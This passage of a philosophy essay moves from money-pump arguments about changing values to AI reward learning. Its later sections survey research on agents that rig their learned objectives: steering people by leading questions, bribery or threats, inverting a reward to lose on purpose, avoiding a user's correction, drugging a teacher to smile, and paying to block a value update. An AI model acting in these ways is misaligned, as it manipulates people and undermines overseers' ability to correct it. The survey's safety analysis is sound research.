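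He shows this first for beliefs. The bettor from the first section, who is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall and 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet, is certain to lose money on a particular pair of bets. But suppose the only bet on offer is a £9 ticket that pays £10 if Andi is under five feet. The bettor buys it, while someone who is 70 per cent confident of the same claim does not. If Andi is under five feet, the incoherent bettor ends up £1 better off.

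The same goes for someone who prefers *Hamilton* in the morning and *In the Heights* in the afternoon, and who pays twice for a ticket he could have had for free. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have paid nothing. But if his friend offered him the choice only in the morning, he would then take *In the Heights*, which is worse by the morning preferences he actually has. A steady preference for *Hamilton* would be no better by his afternoon preferences.

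On its own, this reply would excuse a bettor who is more confident that Andi is under five feet tall than that Andi is under six. Hardly anyone thinks that is fine, and Pettigrew agrees that something is wrong with the bettor. He thinks the explanation lies in how the two levels of confidence perform over many bets.

### Averaging over bets

Suppose a bookie offers a £100 ticket on each of the two claims about Andi, at a price picked at random between nothing and £100. A person with confidence *c* in a claim buys its ticket whenever the price is below 100*c* pounds, so at 90 per cent confidence she pays anything up to £90. Averaged over all the possible prices, she gains 100*c* − 50*c*² pounds if the claim is true and loses 50*c*² pounds if it is false. The table shows the combined result of the two tickets for the incoherent bettor and for someone who is 65 per cent confident of both claims.

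| Andi's height | 90% and 40% confident | 65% confident of both |
|---|---|---|
| Under five feet | £81.50 | £87.75 |
| Between five and six feet | −£8.50 | £22.75 |
| Over six feet | −£48.50 | −£42.25 |

The second person does better however tall Andi is. She still misses some good bets, including the £9 ticket, but she gains more elsewhere than she loses by missing them.

The example is an instance of a general result. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish studied scores of this kind, which rate a level of confidence by the average payoff of the bets it leads someone to take. He showed that every such score is a strictly proper scoring rule, whatever weights the different prices get, and that every strictly proper scoring rule comes from some weighting of prices. Under these rules, a person always expects her own level of confidence to score better than any other. A theorem that Pettigrew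 credits to de Finetti, Savage and others then implies that if someone's levels of confidence break the laws of probability, some other set scores higher than hers in every possible situation. She is worse off on average even if no bookie sets out to trap her, and Pettigrew takes this to be a good reason to obey the laws of probability.

The calculation needs a fixed measure of how good each payoff is. A pound in the table is worth the same whatever the bettor believes, so both columns use the same scale. Pettigrew thinks no similar calculation can work for changing values, because the values needed to measure the payoffs are the ones that change. The person with the theatre tickets should end up at *Hamilton* according to his morning preferences and at *In the Heights* according to his afternoon preferences, and there is no third point of view from which to add up how well he has done.

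### Two unrelated offers

But some losses are bad from both points of view, and these are a problem for Pettigrew's reply. Take the agent that values jazz at £60 and opera at £40 in the morning, and the reverse by evening, whatever it does. Suppose nobody is trying to exploit it, and it will get only one offer all day. With a 50 per cent chance, it starts with an opera ticket and can swap it for jazz in the morning for £10. Otherwise it starts with a jazz ticket and can swap it for opera in the evening for £10. If it acts on its current values, it accepts whichever offer comes. Compared with refusing, accepting has these results:

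| | If the offer comes in the morning | If the offer comes in the evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the morning values | +£10 | −£30 | −£10 |
| By the evening values | −£30 | +£10 | −£10 |

An agent that refused both offers would do better on average by either set of values. Pettigrew is right that we can't judge the agent by one set alone, but here we don't have to, because the two sets agree. This holds as long as the chance of a morning offer is between one-quarter and three-quarters. Outside that range, one set favours accepting both offers.

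The example also bears on how likely the agent is to meet an exploiter. Pettigrew correctly says that he has no reason to expect a friend with two theatre tickets, the right prices and a second offer in the afternoon. This would be a good answer if only a planned sequence of offers could hurt him, but anyone whose values change also pays ordinary switching costs, such as retraining fees or a forfeited deposit, to people who have never thought about exploiting them.

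An agent can incur a loss without making a mistake, though. Someone who often moves house spends a lot on removal vans, and may be right to. How often the agent meets such offers affects how much it should give up to keep its tastes steady, if it can, but not whether those tastes are irrational.

The average also does not settle what the agent should do when an offer arrives. Once the morning offer has come, the agent knows that there will be no evening one, and by its morning values swapping is £10 better than refusing. It could refuse only by sticking to a policy that looked good before it knew which offer it would get, as a resolute planner would. Following the rule "act on your present values" therefore has bad results by those same values, and many philosophers would reject a rule for that reason. Samuel Fullhart argues that they are wrong to, because a theory can be self-defeating in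 this way and still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticising people. If he is right, the table gives the agent a reason to wish it were the kind of agent that refuses, but does not show that accepting is irrational.

### What the pump might reveal

Some defenders of Dutch book arguments say that the book is a vivid way of showing that a person's attitudes conflict, and that the irrationality lies in the conflict, whether or not anybody exploits it. Pettigrew attributes this reading to Christensen and to Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993), which treats the story of the bookie as a drama. This reading deals with the worry that a person may never meet a bookie, since the bettor who is 90 per cent and 40 per cent confident about Andi's height has inconsistent opinions even if she never bets.

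Pettigrew answers that the same move doesn't help with changing values. Preferring *Hamilton* in the morning plainly conflicts with preferring *In the Heights* in the afternoon, so nobody needs a money pump to discover the conflict. The open question is whether it is irrational to have conflicting preferences at different times, and a money pump can't settle that. He seems right, because the bettor holds both opinions at once and has to act on them together, while the theatregoer has only one of the preferences whenever he acts.

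### Whether the trades add up

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick raised a different doubt, about inferring that trades are acceptable together because each is acceptable alone. This inference assumes that the value of a set of trades is the sum of their separate values, but people often have good reason to value a set differently. Schwarz gives the example of someone who has already placed a large bet that she will buy no more bets today. She should turn down nearly every further bet, even one that would be attractive on its own. Incoherent bettors can also consider the net result of their bets, and it is then unclear why they should accept every bet in a set that guarantees a loss.

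Schick's objection is strongest when all the trades are offered at once. It is weaker when the agent's values change between trades. By the time the seller offers to swap the jazz ticket back for opera, the agent can't recover the first £10, so it can take that payment fully into account and still do better by its new values if it accepts. Considering all the trades together helps only if the agent does so before the first one, which makes it a sophisticated planner.

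Even that doesn't help when the seller charges the agent £15 to withdraw an evening offer. The agent makes one payment and no other trades, so there are no separate values to add. Schick's point also doesn't apply to the two unrelated offers, because the agent only ever receives one of them. His point is a reason to doubt some Dutch book arguments, but it does little to settle the dispute over changing values.

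### Changing one's mind once, and all the time

Sarah Moss's work on changing one's mind contains another argument against inferring irrationality from exploitability, which Pettigrew finds compelling. The inference would count some ordinary changes of mind as irrational. Suppose a woman judges on Monday that a flat near her office would suit her best, and puts down a £200 deposit. On Tuesday she reconsiders, with no new information, and decides she would rather live by the park. She gives up the deposit and takes the other flat, which she could have had on Monday without losing £200. Anyone who calls this irrational has to say on which day she went wrong, but she acted on her considered judgement on both days. Saying that she should never have reconsidered would rule out most of the good changes of mind that people make.

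If someone changed her mind every week, people would start to think that something was wrong with her. In *A Puzzle About Fickleness*, Woodard asks why a single change of mind can seem reasonable, even admirable, when constant changes seem irrational. Woodard is writing about belief, and part of her answer is that a person who keeps reconsidering gets evidence that she will not settle on a stable opinion.

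A similar answer works for values. An agent whose taste has switched between opera and jazz every day for a month should expect it to switch again tomorrow. If it pays £10 for a jazz ticket as though it would want jazz for good, it is ignoring evidence about itself. This is the naive planner's mistake, and the agent could correct it without changing how much it likes jazz. This also explains why repeated pumping looks so much worse than paying twice, since the agent has seen how the pump works by the second round, even though that round costs the same as the first.

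### What instrumental rationality requires

Thoma traces the dispute to an ambiguity in "instrumental rationality", or taking good means to one's ends. Decision theorists usually treat an agent's preferences among complete outcomes as its ends. Thoma argues that by this standard the money-pump argument fails even against circular preferences. The candidate in the dean's office would prefer some other contract to whichever one he had, so ending up with a contract he likes less than another does not show that being pumped is a distinctive failure.

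Thoma thinks the argument sounds convincing because people are applying another standard, the agent's more basic desires for particular features of outcomes. The candidate has done badly by that standard, because he wants money and has handed over $60 for nothing. But he could have avoided the loss without giving up his circular preferences, either by declining to act on them at the crucial moment or by changing them while he was in the dean's office and returning to them afterwards. Either would have made his dispositions to choose less stable, which is a drawback only if he wants them to be stable. She concludes that the core requirements of decision theory bind only agents that want their dispositions to be stable over time and across situations.

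Her argument is mainly about agents whose preferences are disorderly, but it also helps with those whose values change. The agent in the opera and jazz pump wants money both in the morning and in the evening. The pump leaves it with its original ticket and £20 less, so it ends up worse off by a desire that never changed. This is compatible with Pettigrew's point that there is no fixed utility function, because part of the agent's values is fixed, and that part is enough to fault the pump as a whole. It gives few grounds for faulting anything else. A constant desire for money doesn't settle whether a jazz ticket is worth an extra £10, so it gives no grounds for objecting to the morning swap alone.

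Basic desires can also make it rational to act against a preference. Thoma discusses people whose preferences shift temporarily under temptation and stop reflecting what they really want. They have a reason to resist, because giving in would not serve their basic desires. A person whose basic desires have themselves changed, like the socialist nobleman who turns conservative at 60, does not have this reason.

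### One agent or several

Someone who thinks that exploitability is irrational must hold that a person's choices at different times should be judged by a common standard, as the parts of a single choice are. Otherwise, no one can be accused of irrationality when the morning choice and the evening choice are each correct and only the pair is bad. Alice's chocolate is the most favourable case for this view, because each of her selves wants more chocolate on the day it exists, and by Thursday she has had less on both days than if she had never traded.

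Judging the pair of trades by a common standard does not by itself require an agent to keep its values fixed. That conclusion also requires blaming the loss on the change in values, rather than on poor foresight or a failure to keep to a plan. When the change is unavoidable and a seller charges for withdrawing an offer, foresight does not prevent the loss. The objection must then be that a unified agent would either not change in this way or would keep to a plan its later self no longer prefers. This is a demanding standard for Parfit's nobleman, because he has forty years in which to rethink his politics.

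Pettigrew treats a person's selves as members of one "corporate entity" and asks her to give weight to all of them when she decides. So he can't quite say that her selves are as separate as the husband and wife in Christensen's example, who lose money to a bookie because they disagree about the weather. Others on his side could say this and conclude that nobody is at fault when she is exploited. Pettigrew has to hold that her selves owe each other consideration but need not agree, and that what she owes them can shift as she changes.

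Parfit's view suggests that whether being exploitable is irrational may be a matter of degree. If a person's unity over time consists in connections that fade, a person is closer to being a single agent over one day than between the ages of 20 and 60. Paying twice for the same theatre ticket in a day then looks like carelessness, because the person who pays in the afternoon remembers the morning and has nearly all the same concerns. The nobleman's two gifts look more like a conflict between two distinct but related agents.

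## Agents that learn their reward function while acting on it

The designers of an artificial agent have much more control over how its values change than people have over changes in their own. Some researchers have proposed agents that start out unsure what they should want and learn it as they act. Such an agent tries to score highly on a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events. Because it acts while it is still learning, it can foresee that what it does now will affect which reward function it ends up with. It can then choose a sure loss in a single step, even if it has perfect foresight and nobody is selling it anything.

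### Why an agent might be unsure of its objective

Good reward functions are hard to write. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe the usual process, in which a designer starts with a simple function, watches the agent find unwanted behaviour that scores well, and adds requirements. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward function as too complex to write down exactly, so in practice an agent pursues an approximation. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, warns that a superintelligent machine would do what its program specified even if that fitted human intentions poorly, and discusses systems that could instead learn what to value.

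In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed rules for an agent that learns its utility function while acting. The agent assigns probabilities to several utility functions and revises them based on its actions and observations. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich without information on whether its customer is at home or at work. Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1, the two places are equally likely, and checking where the customer is lowers the total by 0.1. The drone's current values are split evenly between the two places, so by those values either delivery is worth 0.5 even after checking, and checking looks like a waste. By the values the drone will have after it checks, checking and then delivering is worth 0.9.

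*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that an agent that judges its future acts by its present values will generally resist learning new ones. A value learner therefore has to judge a plan by the values it will hold at the end, but this gives it a reason to care which values it acquires. Armstrong suggests it might steer them by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, using leading questions, or, in extreme cases, bribing or threatening someone for the answer it wants.

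### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each. The full record of actions and observations is a *complete history*, *h*. The agent's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing actions. Its *environment*, μ, determines how likely each observation is. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it assigns a probability to each possible one.

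A *learning process* is any rule that gives each reward function R a probability once the history is complete, written P(R | *h*). The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) × [Σ P(R | *h*) × R(*h*)]

The outer sum runs over complete histories and the inner sum over reward functions. For each possible history, the agent works out which reward functions it would hold after that history and how well the history scores under them.

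This definition of learning is so broad that it includes an agent that writes a reward function on the ground and then reads it back. Two further conditions separate real learning from such cases.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle the reward function, or at least its probability. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for every reward function and history,

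P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | *h*)

where the sum runs over environments. The agent then learns about its reward function only by learning which environment it is in.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't shift its expected result. To state this exactly, let E(*h*) be the average of the reward functions the agent might hold after *h*, weighted by their probabilities. (The average of two reward functions gives each history the average of their two scores.) The process is unriggable if, from any point *k* in a history, the sum

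Σ P(*h* | *k*, π) × E(*h*)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can learn more about its environment by investigating further but can't change what it should expect to find.

### Asking a parent about a career

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent. Whichever career that parent names becomes the child's reward function. The banker reward is easier to earn, so the child will score 10 if the parent says "banker" and 1 if the parent says "doctor". Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the child believes the parents will say.

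| What the child believes | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

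In the first case, the parents already favour one career, and the child can learn which by asking either of them. In the third, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, and will ask the mother.

In the second case, the child isn't learning a fact that was there before it asked, although it seems to be because it can't predict either answer. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain of banking, so banking would have to be the right career in every environment where she gives that answer, including this one. If it asks the father, the same reasoning makes medicine the right career in this environment, and the two can't both be right.

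### Paying to ask the mother

In the riggable case, the child manipulates the result but loses nothing, because asking the mother carries no penalty. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her under both reward functions.

| | By the banker function | By the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the mother is now worse by 1 in both columns. But if the child asks her, it ends up with the banker function and scores 9, and if it asks the father, it ends up with the doctor function and scores 1. So it asks the mother, and would do so for any penalty below 9.

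Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. One policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if every possible outcome of the first scores lower than every possible outcome of the second, under every reward function the agent could come to hold. This is a sure loss by the strictest measure used for the opera and jazz tickets.

Rohin Shah's summary of the paper, in a 2020 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, gives a more familiar example. A student called Sandra has to find out when a project is due. If she couldn't influence the deadline, she would start work today, whatever it was. But she can persuade her teacher to set a later one, so she spends today doing that. For any given deadline, she would have done better to start work today.

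Armstrong and colleagues prove that this can't happen to an agent with an unriggable process (their Proposition 6). For each reward function, the proof picks a threshold between the scores of the two policies. In the table, 9.5 separates the banker scores and 0.5 separates the doctor scores. Suppose all four pairs of answers are equally likely. The child then expects the same average reward function whichever parent it asks, so the average threshold, 5, applies to both policies. Asking the father has an expected score of 5.5 and asking the mother 4.5, so the child asks the father. In general, the better policy must score above the average threshold and the worse one below it. In the riggable case, the proof fails because the two policies no longer share a threshold, and the child compares a score just below the banker threshold with one just above the doctor threshold.

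Theorem 7 gives a kind of converse. If a process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves averages, and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged.

To prove this, Armstrong and colleagues take the last point at which two actions, *a* and *b*, lead to different expected reward functions. They relabel every function so that it gives 1 less for *a* than for *b*, and 0 if the agent does neither. They choose the labels so that the expected function after *a* gives 1 for *a* and 2 for *b*, while the expected function after *b* gives −1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. The agent compares 1 for *a* with 0 for *b*, so it does *a*, although every function gives *b* the higher reward.

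The theorem shows that a riggable process would produce a loss for some choice of rewards, much as an exploitable agent would lose money if the right offers came along. It doesn't imply that every agent with such a process will lose something, since the child who can ask the mother without penalty loses nothing.

### A sure loss without a seller

Every money pump needs a seller, or at least a series of prices that happen to suit one, whereas the child's loss requires only a penalty for getting the more convenient answer. A seller could still profit by charging for access to the mother, but the child loses whether or not anyone collects the penalty.

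Foresight causes the child's loss, because the child accepts the penalty as a result of correctly predicting both parents' answers. If it had no idea which parent would say what, it would expect 4.5 from asking the mother and 5.5 from asking the father, and would avoid the penalty. Resolute planning wouldn't help either, since the child makes a single choice and never wants to depart from it.

The agent is exploitable because it judges each option by the values that option will give it, then compares the scores as if they were on one scale. An agent that gives equal weight to its morning and evening selves makes a similar comparison when, as in the Stoic objection, it pays for a session that will make it love the ticket it already has. The value learner differs in giving all the weight to its last self.

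There is a reply on the child's behalf. The value formula amounts to a single reward function that never changes, which gives each history the score

Σ P(R | *h*) × R(*h*)

This function gives asking the mother a score of 9 and asking the father a score of 1, so by its standard the child made the right choice. An agent that maximises one constant function with full foresight can't be pumped, as judged by that function. *Value learners & wireheading* makes a related point about Dewey's proposal, that letting a utility function depend on history just produces another utility function. Armstrong and colleagues add that nobody can tell from the combined function alone whether the process behind it is riggable, so they criticise the process and not the agent's behaviour.

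The reply seems correct as a defence of the agent's consistency, but it doesn't help the designer. Someone who builds a value learner wants it to serve whichever candidate reward function is right, and doesn't care about the combined function for its own sake. Whether the right function is the banker's or the doctor's, the designer is 1 worse off than if the agent had asked the father and then done just as well by that function. When somebody built the agent for a purpose, it is fairly clear that the designer's standard should measure the loss, whereas it is hard to settle whose standard applies to a person whose values change.

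### When the expected values stay the same

Under an unriggable process, each step leaves the agent's expected final reward function unchanged on average. This has the same form as Desire Reflection, the principle that present values should match expected future ones. The agent satisfies the principle almost by definition, because its present values are its expectation of its final ones.

A predictable change that the agent can't affect therefore does it no harm. If Fernando were a value learner of this kind, he would want to leave his money to his children from the start, because he would already be judging by the values he will have when he retires. This differs from an agent that foresees a change in its objective but still acts on its current one.

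Armstrong had proposed a condition of this sort in 2015, which he called "conservation of expected ethics" and compared to van Fraassen's Reflection. He also showed that it isn't enough. In his "Cake or Death" example, named after a comedy sketch, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can produce three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it doesn't ask which is right, it will produce three of the easier option, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Suppose it expects that a reliable source, if asked, would say the harder option is right. It would then produce one of those, worth 1, so it prefers not to ask. Yet the condition is met, because asking would leave the probability that cake is right at 50 per cent on average.

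Armstrong and colleagues' chess example has the same structure. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its reward function favours a win for its own side. Before the toss, the agent can invert its reward without changing which side it plays. Either way, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent inverts its reward and plays to lose.

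Suppose the agent would win one game in ten if it tried. Trying to win has a value of 0.1, while inverting the reward and losing deliberately has a value of nearly 1. But the two policies do equally well when judged by a fixed preference for white to win. If the agent tries to win, white wins 10 per cent of the games when the agent plays white and 90 per cent when it plays black, an average of 50 per cent. If the agent always loses on purpose, white wins none of the games when the agent plays white and all of them when it plays black, which also averages 50 per cent. A test for sure loss therefore can't detect the inversion, even though the agent is doing the opposite of what its designers intended.

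In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong 2020), Ryan Carey suggests a comparison with medical trials. An unriggable process is like a treatment with no average effect, while an uninfluenceable one is like a treatment with no effect on any individual. A drug that cures as many patients as it harms has no average effect, but it still affects individual patients. Likewise, inverting the reward changes what the agent wants in every game.

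As a remedy, Armstrong proposed in 2015 that the expected probability of each set of values must stay the same given any fact. This rules out the chess agent, because if the coin lands heads, inverting the reward lowers from 1 to 0 the chance that the agent will want white to win. However, he didn't know how to design an agent that meets this condition, and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

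### How close the two conditions are

Armstrong and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the agent the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policy. In this sense the two conditions are nearly equivalent, which seems to make the chess example less worrying.

The career example with four equally likely pairs of answers shows how this is possible. Suppose the right reward function is twice the banker function if both parents would say "banker", twice the doctor function if both would say "doctor", and zero if they would disagree. The child now has facts to learn. If its mother says "banker", there is a 50 per cent chance that its father would agree, so the expected reward function is half of twice the banker function, which is the banker function. The child therefore behaves exactly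 as before.

The general proof builds a reward function for each environment one observation at a time. It starts with the average the agent initially expects, then adds the shift that each possible action would have produced in that environment. When the agent takes one action, the shifts from the actions it didn't take average to zero, which leaves the shift it observes.

The equivalence can require impossible environments. If the child chose a parent and then saw both parents' written answers, it would know which of the four environments it was in, and the construction would fail. Armstrong and colleagues fix this by adding 12 environments in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. The effects of these environments cancel, so the child's predictions stay the same. The chess game needs the same fix, with environments in which how the coin lands depends on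 whether the agent inverted its reward. An agent that counts as learning only because of such environments is not learning anything its designers would recognise, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance.

### The reward in the envelope

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues introduce the method with the example of a reward function written on paper and sealed in an envelope. If an agent is told to pursue the reward function someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't affect what that function is. If it is told to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. The method is to tell the agent to pursue what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

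The general method is to choose a default policy in advance. In each environment, that policy leads to certain histories, and the original learning process gives each of those histories its probabilities over reward functions. The agent adopts the resulting probabilities whatever it actually does:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(*h* | default policy, μ) × P(R | *h*)

In the career example, the default could be to ask the mother. The child's reward function is then the one she would name if asked. If the child already knows what she would say, it doesn't need to incur the penalty.

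Armstrong and colleagues tested this remedy on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts one square south of the money and one square north of a stethoscope, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. The banker function gives a reward of 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives a reward of 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every step. The first parent the agent reaches determines its reward function. If it reaches neither, it weights the two functions equally.

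The experimenters trained an ordinary learner and a counterfactual one, whose default policy was to go straight to the mother. They used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the value of each action by repeated trial. They ran each set-up 1,000 times. The table gives the values of the learned policies. The true score treats the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual learner |
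|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner knows what its mother will say. But its learning process counts only answers it has heard, so it takes four extra steps to go to her and come back. Walking straight to the money would have scored 0.4 higher under both reward functions, so the loss is certain regardless of whose answer is correct.

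The second row shows an agent that chooses not to learn. It knows that either parent would say "doctor", and that asking would leave it with at most 0.7. If it never asks, it still gives the banker function half the weight, so taking the money is worth half of 10, minus 0.1, or 4.9. Under the doctor function, which both parents favour, it has taken one step and achieved nothing. Unlike the first row, this is not a sure loss, because taking the money is the best action under the banker function.

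The gridworld agent avoids refining its values because its rule lets it gain from staying undecided. Other agents that can refine their values need not avoid doing so. London and Mohseni (2025) find that realistic agents who refine their preferences systematically do better than naive expected utility maximisers, both individually and collectively.

In the third row, the ordinary learner asks its father because he is nearer. When the parents disagree, it pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45. That figure depends on stipulating that the mother is right. A designer who trusted the father would have picked a different default, and the ordinary learner would have done nothing wrong.

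The experiment confirms that a standard training method produces the behaviour the theory predicts. It gives little evidence about how often larger systems would behave this way, because the experimenters wrote the faulty learning rule themselves and the agent had only 36 possible states (12 squares times three states of belief).

### What has to be settled in advance

The counterfactual remedy requires someone to choose a good default policy before the agent starts. The agent must also work out what would have happened under that policy. This is easy if it already knows its mother's opinion, but much harder if it has to infer what a person would have written had the agent never been switched on.

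Some learning methods that seem careful are also riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post explaining the 2020 paper, describes an AI that meets two guards, one truthful and one a liar, and is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. If it asks a guard at random and takes the answer as the truth, its learning process is uninfluenceable, though it may well learn the wrong thing. If it instead accepts an answer only once it is sure which guard is truthful, it may discover that the truthful guard is about to say "cake" when death is easier to provide. It can then stop investigating before it becomes certain, or force the guard to change his answer. The counterfactual version combines the advantages of both methods by using what the truthful guard would have said if the AI had asked him immediately.

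Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit. They think any learning process that humans can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to avoid rigging has to specify a great deal rigorously beforehand. In the career example, this includes defining "parent" and "asking" precisely enough for a machine. Specifying so much in advance takes away some of designers' freedom to correct their mistakes as they notice them, which is part of the appeal of learned rewards.

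*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a recent proposal in which a neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with its user and environment. If a user asks for help with fitness, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and it could adapt as the user's goals became clearer. If the agent anticipates this and is scored by the reward function it ends up with, it has a reason to steer the user towards goals that are easy to meet.

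A designer can remove riggability without imagining what would have happened, by adding a correction to the reward function after each action so that its expected value stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues show that this can produce odd goals. Suppose one action sets the reward function to R, while another sets it to R or S by a fair coin flip. If the first action is the default, the correction for the second is half of R minus half of S. When the flip gives R, the agent therefore pursues one and a half times R minus half of S, which gives it an unintended reason to make things worse by the standard of S.

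An uninfluenceable learning process still allows other kinds of manipulation. A reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent that is certain from the start that its reward function measures how much its teacher smiles. Its learning process is uninfluenceable because nothing it does can change that function, but it still has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The objection is sound, but it concerns a bad reward function rather than a bad way of learning one. Making the learning process uninfluenceable prevents the agent from changing its reward function but doesn't ensure that the function is good.

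### Training the learner's judgement as well

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah instead thinks the trouble arises because designers train the agent to act well but give it a fixed, imperfect rule for drawing conclusions, so it learns to exploit the rule. In his example, a robot infers that Alice likes apples if it sees her eat an apple, and that she likes bananas if it sees her eat a banana. Apples are easier for it to pick up, so it throws away the bananas, watches Alice eat an apple because there is nothing else, and concludes that she likes apples.

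Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer apples or bananas, the robot can deliver an apple 90 per cent of the time and a banana 50 per cent of the time, and only the fruit she prefers counts. If the robot leaves both fruits and learns which she prefers, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time on average. If it throws away the bananas and uses the faulty rule, it expects to succeed 90 per cent of the time. A robot that reasoned properly would realise that, with no bananas left, Alice would eat the apple whichever fruit she preferred. It would still think there was a 50 per cent chance that she preferred bananas, so it would expect to succeed only 45 per cent of the time if it threw them away.

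Shah suggests training the robot's conclusions along with its actions, which is roughly what happens in an *assistance game*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) explains that the assistant and the person share a reward function that the assistant doesn't know at first. The assistant's performance depends on the person's true reward, not their feedback, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving them. In the version that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies, the person's objective is part of the starting conditions and only the person can observe it. If the objective stays fixed, a correct learner in such a game is uninfluenceable, because it is learning a fact it can't alter.

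*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises a result showing that uncertainty of this kind can also make an agent willing to be switched off. Suppose a robot thinks an act has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the user knows which it is and will press the off switch in the bad case, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot keeps the switch working because the user's decision gives it information about whether the act is good.

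All of this requires an accurate model of how people behave. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, what the assistant should conclude from a person's action depends on what that person would have done with each possible objective. Shah acknowledges that bad things happen if the assistant starts with the wrong assumptions, and its faulty conclusions could then make it exploitable again. *AssistanceZero* lists the need for a model of the human and the heavy computation required to plan under uncertainty about rewards among the reasons few developers have used assistance games. Research on the learning problem continues with *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), which studies an assistant that plays many rounds with a person and sees the person's actions and the resulting reward, but never the underlying preference.

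Assistance games usually also assume that the assistant can't change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption and compares eight ways of defining the assistant's goal. Each either tends to cause influence people would not want or makes the assistant too cautious.

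## AI systems whose objectives or users will change

The child who chooses which parent to ask about a career judges each option by the reward function the child will end up with. Designers can instead build an agent that judges every option by its current reward function, even if it knows that someone will replace that function later. Such an agent gains nothing by arranging an easier objective for itself, because it scores the results by the old one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) traces this design to Jürgen Schmidhuber and works out how such an agent acts when it expects its reward function to change.

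### Planning for the change or ignoring it

In one example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also switch the reward for rocks or diamonds by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, ensures that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded and collects them all.

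An agent that judges by its current function leaves those squares alone, but whether it avoids the user depends on how it plans. If it takes the correction into account, it predicts that it would stop collecting rocks once corrected, so it avoids the user. If it plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user. The user then corrects it, and it collects diamonds as intended.

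The agent that takes the change into account is a sophisticated planner. The agent that ignores the change acts like a naive planner, but it need not share the naive planner's false belief about herself and may predict the change perfectly. Its designers have kept that prediction out of its planning, so better information would not alter what it does.

A small decision tree shows how much battery charge each agent will spend to block a change to its values. On Monday, a robot values each rock at 1 and each diamond at 0. An update due that night will swap these values. On Tuesday, the robot can collect either 10 rocks or 12 diamonds. Each unit of charge it has left is worth 1 both before and after the update, and on Monday it can spend *c* units to block the update.

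| Monday's choice | What follows on Tuesday | By the rock function | By the diamond function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the update | 10 rocks | 10 − *c* | −*c* |
| Let it through | 12 diamonds | 0 | 12 |

The robot that foresees the change compares 10 − *c* with 0. It will give up anything under 10 to prevent the update and would want at least 10 to permit it. The robot that ignores the change expects to collect 10 rocks either way, so it will give up nothing to prevent the update and asks for nothing to permit it. An ordinary learner compares 10 with 12 and would give up to 2 to cause the update.

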